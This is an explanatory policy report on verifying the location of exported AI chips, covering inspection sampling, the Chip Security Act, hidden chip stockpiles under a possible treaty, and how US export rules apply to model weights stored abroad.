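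A location tracker packed with a shipment can help locate chips that are switched off, because it has its own battery. US authorities have secretly put trackers in shipments of advanced chips that they considered at high risk of diversion, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). But a tracker follows the packaging, and smugglers who relabel every unit, as in Operation Gatekeeper, may well find it and leave it behind. Trackers are best for following a few suspicious shipments without the owner's knowledge. They would work badly as a general requirement, because everyone would know to look for them.

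Cameras could watch a warehouse continuously. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating containers, and inspectors can combine these with laser scanners that detect movement across an invisible boundary. Avellar and Grunewald suggest adapting both for data centres. They may suit a warehouse even better, because crates are supposed to stay still and any movement would need an explanation. The main danger is a fake AI-generated video feed, so each camera would sign its footage and be in view of another camera.

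Where fixed cameras are impractical, an auditor could direct a staff member through the building by video, asking them to hold up a code or open a particular crate. Avellar and Grunewald rate both fixed cameras and guided video inspections as only moderately effective.

They rate random return requests more highly. BIS would pick a few serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office. The agency could lend replacements for chips in use. The method works whether a chip is boxed or running, and the inspector doesn't have to travel.

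An owner who had sent 50 chips to China could probably get one back before the deadline, because a flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes about four hours. Avellar and Grunewald propose requiring an established courier, whose records should show where the parcel came from. Repeated requests would also make carrying chips back across borders increasingly risky.

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) judged five categories of location-checking methods by whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and timing a chip's replies met all four criteria, according to an interview with one of the researchers in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). Sending chips in by post fell short on security. A chip that is switched off can't reply, so if CSET is right, a regulator that wants dependable evidence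 of its location has to inspect it in person.

### How many boxes must an inspector open?

An inspector doesn't have to open all of them. Suppose a share *f* of an owner's servers is missing, and the inspector chooses *n* serial numbers at random from the seller's records. Each choice has a probability of 1 − *f* of being a server that is present, so the chance of picking at least one that is missing is

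1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If 5% are missing, 59 checks find a gap with a probability of 1 − 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or about 95%.

| Share missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 37% | 7 | 10 |

The last row is the share of Megaspeed's imported processors that Nvidia did not find at Megaspeed's sites. An inspector who picked seven serial numbers at random from all the imports and asked to see those chips would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one missing from the sites.

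The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the stock. Fifty-nine are enough for 5,000 servers or for 500,000. For a small store, the formula overstates the number needed because it ignores that the inspector won't choose the same server twice. If five of 100 servers are missing, 45 checks are enough.

A clean sample doesn't prove that every server is there. If only 1% of the servers are missing, 59 checks have a 45% chance of finding a missing one. The checks would probably miss a small theft but catch the large diversions that matter most to export control.

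The inspector must also choose servers from the right list, since one supplied by the owner may omit the missing servers. Export filings and licence applications record quantities shipped over time rather than what is at a site today. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's ordinary record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs. The manufacturer's serial numbers are a better basis, but the inspector also needs to know about later sales, or a server that the owner resold legally will appear to be missing.

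Chips also tend to go missing a whole server or rack at a time, so checking eight chips in one server does not give an inspector eight independent chances of finding missing chips. The inspector should therefore sample servers and check every chip in each one.

### Dummy servers and signed replies

The formula holds only if the inspector can recognise a missing server. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that people set out dummy servers and swapped serial-number stickers to hide that servers were missing. If an inspector spots only half of the dummies, each check is half as likely to expose a missing server, and a 95% chance of finding at least one when 5% are missing takes 119 checks instead of 59. If the dummies look exactly like real servers from the outside, even a complete count will not reveal that any are missing.

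Powering up the chosen server solves most of this problem. The inspector connects a laptop, sends each chip a fresh random number to sign, and checks that the signature belongs to the chip with that serial number. An empty case can't produce a signature, and a cheaper chip with a false label has the wrong key. Avellar and Grunewald suggest checking serial numbers first and using a signed reply as confirmation, because getting the signed reply takes longer.

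A determined cheat could hide a modem in the dummy and forward the challenge to the real chip in China. But sending the challenge from Johor to Shenzhen and back would add at least 26 milliseconds, while a server on the same table should answer with almost no travel time. The inspector can detect the delay if an honest chip's signing time is short and consistent.

This also makes boxed stock much easier to check. The owner of 5,000 servers would need to unpack and start only 59 of them, provided the inspector picks the boxes after arriving and nobody can refuse to open one. A licence could treat a refusal, such as the one Nvidia's chief executive described at Megaspeed, as a failed check.

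With a week's notice, an owner might borrow real servers from another company and relabel them. The signatures would reveal the substitution, but an inspector who relied on stickers would probably miss it. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify the identity of the company's representatives too.

### Who would make the visits?

An end-use check is what BIS calls a visit to confirm that an exported item is where the exporter said it would be. BIS had about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad in 2024, though the number may have changed since, and they check many goods besides chips.

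If an officer and a helper can unpack, start and test ten servers a day, a sample of 59 takes six days. Twelve officers working 240 days a year could then make at most 480 such visits, and far fewer after allowing for travel and other duties. BIS could inspect the largest and most suspicious stockpiles regularly, but not every reseller's stock.

More money would help, but Avellar and Grunewald think BIS would still be short even with the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for the agency in fiscal year 2027. They propose letting BIS accredit private auditors to carry out inspections, much as companies already use outside accountants. No such accreditation exists yet. An auditor paid by the owner may be reluctant to find problems, so BIS would probably have to assign the auditors itself or repeat some of their checks.

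Timed replies need much less labour than inspections. CSET's researchers simulated more than ten million scenarios and found none in which inspections detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies. That result is less helpful for storage, because a chip that is switched off can't reply. A regulator could use timed replies for running chips and save most of its inspections for boxed chips and chips that have stopped replying.

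### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of location check through the Chip Security Act. House members introduced the bill on 15 May 2025, and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended text by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

Supporters then tried to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, submitted it as an amendment to the House version in June 2026. In July, Senator Jim Banks's office reported in *Tech* (2026) that it would be in the Senate's package of amendments. By November, the Senate version contained it and two other bills on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers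 push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the last committee chair who had to agree, approved putting the act in the final defence bill. Eastland reports that the three chip bills changed little in the negotiations. The act will probably become law, but as of 4 December congressional leaders had not released the defence bill's final text and Congress had not passed the bill.

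The June text is therefore the best available guide. As Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, drafted it, the Commerce Department would have 210 days to report on possible methods, 270 days to propose rules and a year to make them final. If the president signs the bill in late December 2026, the checks need not be compulsory until late December 2027. They would apply to advanced data-centre chips that somebody exports, reexports or transfers within a foreign country. The department could accept:

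- periodic audits or inventories at the end user's approved site
- periodic statements that all chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company that keeps them under continuous control or from another organisation that the department considers reliable
- timed replies to landmark servers
- other methods that show with significant confidence that nobody has illegally diverted the chip

The text does not mention storage, but an audit can cover a boxed chip. Unsold stock might escape the requirement, because a distributor's warehouse may not count as an "end-user's approved destination". The department could close this gap by approving another method for warehouses. A chip that arrived abroad before the rule and never changes hands or use might also escape the requirement.

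Another provision, which could matter more for storage, would let the department keep a record of each covered chip's location and current user, and require companies to supply the information. This would be similar to the chip register that researchers have proposed. The final rule could also require a report to BIS whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, after a reasonable time for repairs. A chip's failure to respond would then lead to an inquiry, although there could be a good reason for it.

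Huizenga's June text gives the department a good deal of freedom. It requires checks only to the extent consistent with the department's own recommendations, whereas the version the committee approved in March required them "to the maximum extent practicable". The department may also waive the requirements if, among other conditions, it finds that they unduly burden US competitiveness.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose author disclaims any legal experience, criticises the word "periodic" because owners who knew when to expect an audit could move or replace hardware beforehand. This is a fair criticism, given the allegations in the Supermicro case, but the wording doesn't prevent random audits, and the department could require them in its rules.

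### Objections from industry and the replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. But the company now requires some customers to use its own tracking software, so it is hard to argue that tracking running chips is infeasible. The association's objection is stronger for chips that are switched off.

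The cost of timed replies appears modest. Avellar and Grunewald estimate under $1 million to develop the software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a much lower figure from the same IAPS paper, under $1 million for set-up and several years of maintenance. Even $12.5 million a year, divided among a million exported chips, is $12.50 a year per chip, and such chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each. Neither estimate seems to include the staff needed to investigate alarms, which could be the larger expense because chips can go silent for innocent reasons.

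Security is a better reason for caution. Mark Dalton of the R Street Institute argues in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that the requirement would give hackers something new to attack, and that attaching it to the defence bill has prevented a proper debate. Besides the exposed B300s, Lava found a serious flaw in a widely used Nvidia monitoring tool that let an outsider crash the monitoring without logging in. Nvidia has since fixed it.

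The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a US advocacy group that supports the act, replies that operators already collect detailed data on each chip's power use and temperature, which reveal more than a rough location would. It adds that the location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The June text does not fully support that assurance, because it would let the Commerce Department keep its own record of where every covered chip is.

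The group has a better case on the fear of a hidden off switch. The June text of the act does not direct the department to require hardware changes, a kill switch, or a mechanism that confines a chip to one area. A future law could still do so, and Foster's proposal would go some way toward that.

Nvidia has also argued that location checks aren't foolproof. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* accepts this but argues that a large smuggler would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. This is persuasive for data centres but less so for a storeroom of 50 chips, where a smuggler would have far fewer locations to fake.

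Nvidia also argues that smuggling is a "nonfactor", telling Tom's Hardware that the diversion found in recent court cases was "less than one half of one percent". That figure covers only what courts have dealt with. It leaves out undiscovered smuggling, which better location checks would help to measure.

A location check would detect a chip that had been moved to China, but even a perfect check can't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore that might be serving a US company or an intermediary with links to China. Investigating remote use requires customer records. The US rule of November 2026 already requires sellers to ask data centres about these records.

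Finally, foreign customers who don't want American tracking might buy Chinese chips instead. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that having no location checks would hurt sales more, because the government would then have to choose between broad restrictions and large-scale smuggling. This argument has become stronger since November, because the new licence requirement for five countries is one such restriction. Under the June text, the Commerce Department would recommend whether it could relax export limits for chips with location checks, but it wouldn't have to relax any. Chip companies would therefore have to accept the checks before knowing whether they would gain any sales.

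## What could a hidden stockpile do, and would an international inventory find it?

Stored chips compute nothing, so a hidden stockpile matters only for what its owner could do after switching it on. At half their advertised 8-bit speed, 100,000 H100s would perform about 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training any AI model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in mid-2025. The 100,000 chips would pass that limit in under three hours.

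The owner of a hidden stockpile couldn't start the chips quickly, though. Running that many takes a lot of electricity, equipment and people, most of which are easier to notice than crates in a warehouse.

### From the warehouse to a working data centre

The chips would fill 12,500 eight-chip servers. If each server sits on its own 1.2-square-metre pallet and the owner stacks the pallets two high, they take up 7,500 square metres plus aisles. A warehouse that size is large but not unusual, and storing the servers takes hardly any power.

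Running the chips needs far more. An eight-chip H100 server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 per chip. Cooling might add a tenth, which brings the figure to 1.4:

100,000 × 1.4 kW = 140 megawatts.

*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) puts the power requirement at about 150 megawatts, of which the chips use 70. Supplying that much power normally requires high-voltage lines and a substation, which satellites can photograph. The owner could bury the lines, but the digging would also be visible. Utility records would show a load that hardly varies between day and night. Aluminium smelters also use a lot of power, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit all of them to make sure nobody has turned one into a data centre.

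The chips also have to exchange data constantly during training. Teague and colleagues cite a design in which 8,192 chips need 292 network switches. At that ratio, 100,000 chips would need more than 3,500 switches. Suppliers of switches, transformers and cooling plant would receive large orders. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues, 2025) suggests using suppliers' records to find hidden data centres.

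Running a hidden stockpile would also require technicians on site to replace parts and reseat cables, and any of them could reveal it. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour.

All this takes months. The US company xAI said it needed 122 days to set up 100,000 H100s in a former Memphis factory in 2024, which was exceptionally fast.

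An owner who planned ahead could make much of the preparation openly. In 2024 more than 80% of data centres' electricity went to non-AI computing, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). The owner could build a data centre, run ordinary servers in part of it and keep the AI chips in a warehouse nearby. The remaining signs would be several hundred lorry-loads of crates and a jump in electricity use.

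### Splitting the stock into small sites

The owner could also spread the chips over many buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection fails as sites shrink. The table combines its findings with the power figure of 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

| Chips per site | Sites for 100,000 chips | Power per site | What an observer could see from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
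| 100,000 | 1 | 140 MW | High-voltage lines, a substation and a large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 10 | 14 MW | Cooling towers beside an unusually small building |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1.4 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or hotel |
| 100 | 1,000 | 0.14 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites of 10 megawatts or more, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The evidence for this limit is thin. It comes mainly from one program that searches satellite images for data centres. In its test sample, the program recognised every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may well do better, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge.

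A government with 20 sites of 5,000 H100s each would be below the limit, at about 7 megawatts per site. Scher and Thiergart expect that it could still train one large model across all of them, because researchers keep reducing how much data sites have to exchange. They argue that a state could easily afford this even if it raised the cost by 30%.

But more sites mean more people who know about them. If each site had an independent 5% chance of exposure in a year, the chance that at least one of 20 would be exposed is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or 64%. With 100 sites it is over 99%. One discovery would reveal only a small part of the stock, but the serial numbers could lead investigators to the seller and perhaps to the rest.

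A mine or an ordinary industrial building would be a better place for a state to hide a data centre than the seabed. Teague and colleagues find that an underwater data centre would be hard to detect once it was running, because in most open coastal waters its heat would barely change the surface temperature. But the owner would need 75 to 100 steel capsules and a submarine power cable, which perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world could lay, and technicians couldn't easily reach the chips.

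### The planned data centres in western China

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported plans for 39 data centres, mostly in the Chinese regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai, with more than 115,000 Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, which US rules restricted. One state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, was to have about 80,500 of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*.

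At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, the Yiwu site would need about 113 megawatts and would be easy to see from space. The other 38 sites would average about 900 chips and 1.3 megawatts each, small enough for satellites to miss.

Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers* describes how Bloomberg's reporters discovered the plans without satellites, by reading investment approvals, tender documents and company filings, and then confirmed the building site at Yiwu. RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* points to Xinjiang's solar, wind and coal power as the attraction, so the planners probably wanted cheap electricity more than secrecy.

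Public tenders can reveal even small projects, though a covert programme would be very unlikely to issue one. In July 2025 a firm owned by the government of Binhai county, in Jiangsu province, invited bids for 48 servers with a total of 384 H200s, which would draw only about half a megawatt.

None of the people familiar with the US smuggling investigations knew about the Xinjiang project, and they doubted that smugglers could deliver so many chips to one place. Two senior Biden administration officials believed that China had only about 25,000 banned Nvidia chips, according to *China’s ambitious AI push faces supply roadblock in Nvidia chip haul*. Later estimates of smuggling are many times higher, so the doubt about delivery now carries less weight. Still, the reporters found no evidence that China had gathered 115,000 restricted chips or could do so, and the building site was evidence only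 that somebody intended to use them.

### Why hoard chips that lose value?

While everybody else keeps buying, a stock of fixed size becomes a smaller part of the world's computing power. Suppose it starts at 3%, roughly the share that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had taken into China by the end of 2025. If world capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, close to the recent rate, the share becomes

3% ÷ 2.5 = 1.2% after one year, and

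3% ÷ 2.5² = 0.48% after two.

Old chips also need more electricity for the same work. Scher and Thiergart cite performance per watt improving about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, after two years, new chips could match 100,000 H100s with about 55 megawatts instead of 140, so the old ones would be harder to hide.

Yet the old stock also becomes more capable in absolute terms. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better training methods cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold a year. At that rate, 100,000 H100s could in two years train a model that would take 900,000 today. A company competing for customers would care about its share of computing power, but a government that feared somebody might train a dangerous model would have to care about the absolute amount.

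Buyers may also have reasons to hoard chips even though they lose value. A buyer who expects an export ban is choosing between old chips and none. An army might want a reserve in case a war around Taiwan stopped the supply of new chips. Running an existing model takes far fewer chips than training it did, so a few boxed servers could be enough for someone who only wants to run one.

A treaty would give states a stronger reason to stockpile chips. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that states may do so if they expect a worldwide ban on advanced AI development. If the treaty then stopped world computing capacity from growing, a hidden stockpile with 3% of that capacity would keep its share. It could also be most of the computing power available for forbidden training, since inspectors would be watching the other 97%.

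The owner could use such a reserve to break out of the treaty by training a prohibited model before other countries can intervene. Scher and colleagues want chips gathered in known places partly so that other countries could disable them if necessary, which those countries couldn't do to chips they hadn't found.

A stockpile bought three years too early would fall from 3% to about 0.2% of world capacity, while one bought just before the treaty would keep almost all of its share. The most dangerous time for stockpiling would therefore be during the negotiations, before inspectors have any right to inspect. Scher and colleagues want states to start tracking chips before an agreement takes effect, and their draft would allow limits on chip production once it is in force to prevent new stockpiles.

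### Taking the first inventory

No such treaty exists, but Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US non-profit, have drafted one in unusual detail. The United States and China would lead it, and each member would have to find and declare every set of chips on its territory that has more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

The draft seems to cover storage well. It counts chips in one place whether or not they are networked, and its examples of a covered set include three eight-chip H100 servers in the same building. The US reporting rule proposed in 2024 would have missed unconnected chips. The draft also counts broken and surplus chips as working until officials certify their destruction, so an owner couldn't remove chips from the count just by declaring them broken or surplus.

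The draft and the earlier paper by Scher and Thiergart describe much the same process:

1. Owners declare their chips to their government, which has 120 days to give the treaty organisation a register of locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers.
2. Inspectors visit the declared sites and check that a random sample of the chips is there.
3. Officials compare the declarations with several years of sales records from chip companies, server makers and distributors.
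4. They search for chips that nobody declared, with the help of informants, interviews, power records and undercover operations.
5. Owners of small clusters move their chips into larger, monitored data centres and go on using them remotely.
6. Cameras watch the chips from then on. Members update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

The comparison with sales records matters most for boxed chips, because they draw no power and need no cooling. Cameras are necessary because someone can remove chips after a count, as reportedly happened in the DeepSeek case Bloomberg covered.

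Officials would start with the largest clusters, which contain most of the world's computing power. They would aim to be monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100e on day 1, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. The smallest could take two years, even though the treaty text sets a 120-day deadline. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that working in stages could give states more opportunity to hide chips.

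New chips would be much easier to count. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could record each chip as it left and follow it to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if this worked, governments would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began. Any stock they missed then could remain hidden indefinitely.

### How accurate would the count have to be?

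The draft allows small holdings. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so governments need not pursue every university laboratory. Hiding 100,000 chips in lots of 16 would require 6,250 places, and the draft forbids splitting a stock to avoid declaring it.

Errors in the total are a much bigger problem. The world had roughly 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, so a 1% error would be 200,000, enough to hide two stockpiles of 100,000. To rule out even one, the count would have to be accurate to within 0.5%.

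Public information is far from a complete inventory. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to an owner, but identified the buildings for only 15% of the total. That survey covered only large sites, and governments could demand records that researchers never see. Government counts would probably still have a discrepancy, because companies lose invoices and throw away broken boards.

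The draft allows members to use military force, as a last resort, against a state that is developing superintelligent AI. An unexplained gap in the records could therefore have serious consequences. The members would need to agree beforehand how large a gap justifies further inspections, and accept that a gap alone doesn't prove a violation.

### Comparison with nuclear inventories

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades. Under the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard agreement, a state reports all its nuclear material within about a month or two after the agreement takes effect. Inspectors then check whether the report is correct and complete. Checking completeness is harder because it means looking for material the state may have left out.

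South Africa submitted its first report in 1991. Inspectors compared it with years of operating records from the country's enrichment plants and eventually found no sign that anything was missing. In 1993 the government disclosed that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After North Korea submitted its report in 1992, samples from its facilities indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and it refused to let inspectors visit two suspect sites.

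A chip inventory could copy the South African check, using sales records in place of operating records. It would have no equivalent of the North Korean samples, because plutonium contains physical evidence of when and how it was made, while a chip in a declared data centre contains no evidence of other chips its owner has hidden. Scher and Thiergart want governments to treat AI chips as seriously as nuclear material, but concede that lost or stolen chips would be hard to find because they look much like other computers.

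An inventory of AI chips would also have to cover far more places than nuclear inspections do. The agency monitors just over 700 declared nuclear facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres large enough to run 100 H100s, and boxed chips could be in any warehouse.

Chips are easier to deal with than nuclear material in two respects. Inspectors can count chips exactly because they are separate objects, whereas a plant that processes nuclear material as powder or liquid always has some measurement error. A hidden chip also gradually becomes obsolete, at least if others are still allowed to build better ones, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years.

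### Is it becoming too late to count?

Barnett argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development, even if they later agreed that they should. For example, they could lose track of the hardware, because smuggled chips often have no formal records, small buyers are acquiring more chips, and some states may refuse to cooperate. Barnett thinks this would be difficult to reverse, and perhaps impossible if the chips spread widely enough. Chips in a few hidden facilities would be easier to recover, given enough political support.

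Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, so Barnett advises governments to act early by looking for existing stockpiles, requiring tamper-resistant location checks in new chips, and encouraging small customers to rent computing power instead of buying hardware.

The evidence partly supports this concern. Most computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, as Barnett notes, but the absolute number of missing chips matters too. By Epoch AI's median estimate, enough chips have been smuggled into China to fill six stockpiles of 100,000 H100s each, though nobody has shown that a single owner controls that many.

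The rapid growth of computing power gives governments more time than the paper suggests. Suppose they recorded every new chip from the start of 2027 and capacity continued to grow 2.5-fold a year. By the start of 2029, older chips would make up at most

1 ÷ 2.5² = 16%

of the world's computing power, and by 2030 only 6.4%. A treaty signed then would have reliable records for the rest. The older chips would still exist, and better training methods would have made them more useful, so a search would still be necessary. But it would be a much smaller task than an inventory that started with no records.

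### Intrusive inspections and military sites

Governments and companies may not want foreign inspectors in their data centres, because the inspectors could learn trade or military secrets. Barnett replies that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. That is a good precedent for cooperation between rivals, but those inspections covered weapons that the two governments owned. A chip inventory would also have to cover private companies in dozens of countries.

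Barnett also suggests less intrusive methods, such as satellite images, power data and sales records. Satellite images and power data would help inspectors monitor operating data centres but reveal almost nothing about chips in storage. Stored chips are easier to inspect in one respect, because they aren't processing anybody's data. An owner could bring sample servers to a room near the gate, where inspectors could check the chips' signed replies without seeing the rest of the site.

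This would work only for chips that the owner had declared. A state that wanted to hide chips would probably choose a military site, where the draft treaty would allow lighter checks and less access for foreigners. Such a site might not need a public electricity supply. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens of megawatts or more.

Scher and colleagues reply that even secret government programmes have probably bought their chips through traceable channels. An inspector could therefore add up sales to the armed forces and their contractors, then ask to see that many chips. This method works reasonably well for chips bought from known suppliers, but much less well for smuggled ones. Even after showing inspectors every chip it has, an honest government would also struggle to prove that it has no others.

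Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections are technically feasible now if governments want them enough, whereas secure location checks built into chips are at least two years away. Koopmanschap and Barten are less confident about finding what a state has deliberately hidden. They cannot rule out concealed facilities running 10,000 to 100,000 H100e. A stockpile of the same size still in its crates would be harder to find.

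## Do export controls apply to model weights stored abroad?

US export rules still cover many of the model weights that companies store abroad, but they now seldom require a licence for them. In November 2026 BIS repealed the only control-list entry written for weights. General rules remain, such as embargoes and trade blacklists. The Commerce Department can also require a developer, by letter, to get a licence for a particular model, as it did in June 2026. All these rules apply in the same way whether a disk is in a bonded warehouse, an office or a traveller's luggage.

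### What counts as exporting a file

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". A company that uploads weights from California to a server in Frankfurt is exporting them, and so is an engineer who flies there with the file on a disk. Copying the file from Frankfurt to Singapore is a reexport, and giving a copy to another company within Singapore is an in-country transfer. Storing weights, like storing chips, doesn't in itself require a licence.

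US rules also count it as an export when a foreign national in the United States gets access to controlled technology or source code, for example by reading it on a colleague's screen, even if the file never leaves the country. The rules treat this "deemed export" as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The definition excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly.

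It therefore matters whether the law treats weights as technology or as object code. BIS listed them under "technology" in entry 4E091, which it has since repealed. But weights also somewhat resemble object code, because a computer uses them directly and people can't read them. If they counted as object code, showing them to a foreign engineer in California would not be a deemed export, although emailing them to Germany would still be an export.

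### Published weights

Published technology and software are generally not subject to the EAR. Material counts as published if the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on an open website is enough. Anyone may then keep a copy in any country, including China, without considering US export rules for the file, but those rules still apply to the chips that run it.

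Some developers let anyone download their weights but limit redistribution in the licence. On a strict reading of the definition, those weights may not count as published. The definition also doesn't specify who must publish the weights, so it is unclear whether weights that a thief posts online would count.

Unpublished results of fundamental research are also outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. The exclusion ends once they decide to keep the results proprietary, so a university's stored weights could become subject to the EAR even if the files haven't changed.

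### Encrypted storage abroad

Since 2016 the rules have also had an exclusion for encrypted data, in section 734.18. Sending, taking or storing technology or software is not an export, reexport or transfer if it meets four conditions:

- It is unclassified.
- End-to-end encryption protects it.
- The encryption meets a US federal standard (FIPS 140-2 or its successors) or is at least as effective.
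- Nobody intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China.

End-to-end encryption here means that the data stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, and that no third party gets the means to decrypt them. The sender and the recipient can be the same company, so a US developer could keep an encrypted backup with a cloud provider in Singapore without exporting it, provided the developer holds the key itself. Data that only pass through China on the internet don't count as stored there.

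The exclusion is useful for backups but not for running a model, because a server has to decrypt the weights before it can use them. Under section 734.15, anyone who causes a release of technology, even to themselves, needs the same authorisation as for exporting it. Anyone who gives somebody the password also needs authorisation if they know that an unauthorised release will follow. An engineer therefore couldn't avoid a licence requirement by moving an encrypted file to Singapore and emailing the key a month later.

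The table applies these rules to the unpublished weights of a US developer. An export or transfer doesn't necessarily need a licence.

| Event | Treatment under the EAR |
|---|---|
| The developer copies readable weights to its own server in Germany | Export |
| It copies them from Germany to Singapore | Reexport |
| It gives a copy to another company in Singapore | In-country transfer |
| A foreign engineer examines the weights in California | Deemed export if weights are technology |
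| The developer stores an encrypted backup in Germany and keeps the key | Not an export if all four conditions are met |
| It stores the same backup in China | Export |
| A customer in Germany sends questions to the model in Virginia | Disputed |

### The rise and repeal of ECCN 4E091

An Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) identifies an entry on the US control list. BIS created ECCN 4E091 in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The entry covered the unpublished weights of models that developers had trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. At about 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, 100,000 H100s would reach that threshold in

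10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 10<sup>20</sup> = 10<sup>6</sup> seconds, or about 12 days.

Published weights were exempt however large the training run. The law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes another exemption, for closed models that were less powerful than the best open ones, even if they had passed the threshold. The control would therefore have covered fewer closed models whenever someone published a better open one. This was sensible because restricting a closed model achieves little when anyone can download a better one.

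Exporters needed a licence for every country. BIS would presume denial outside a short list of allies, according to the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. But companies headquartered in the United States and certain allied countries could use an exception to send weights to any country not under an arms embargo. The rule also regulated storage to some extent, by setting security conditions for storing the most advanced US weights abroad.

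The entry had its own foreign direct product rule, section 734.9(l), which extended it to weights trained outside the United States. Those weights were subject to the EAR if the data centre that produced them, or an essential part of it, consisted of controlled AI chips that were themselves subject to the EAR. In effect, the rule treated weights as the product of a data centre, just as BIS already treated chips as the product of a chip factory. A Malaysian company that trained a model in Malaysia on Nvidia hardware could have needed a US licence to export it. The rule would still have covered the weights after they were fine-tuned, or compressed by storing each number with fewer digits.

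BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* also warned cloud providers to be suspicious when helping train such a model for a company headquartered in certain countries. Even without sending the customer any hardware, the provider could end up exporting the finished weights.

None of this was ever enforced. The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to the US Government Accountability Office. On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* adds that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told enforcement officials not to apply it.

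The press release didn't amend the regulation, though, and 4E091 remained in the published rules for another 18 months. In May 2026 the GAO concluded that the announcement was a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. The National Law Review pointed out that BIS could have resumed enforcement without notice at any time before the formal repeal. A company with closed weights on a foreign server had to decide how much to rely on the government's promise. The rule of 19 November 2026 ended this uncertainty by removing 4E091 and section 734.9(l), as Holland & Knight explain.

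### What still covers weights

Unpublished US weights now seem to fall into EAR99, the residual class for items that are subject to the EAR but not on the control list. Exporters can send EAR99 items to most places without a licence, but they need one for embargoed countries such as Iran, for companies on the Entity List, and for certain uses, including work on weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence.

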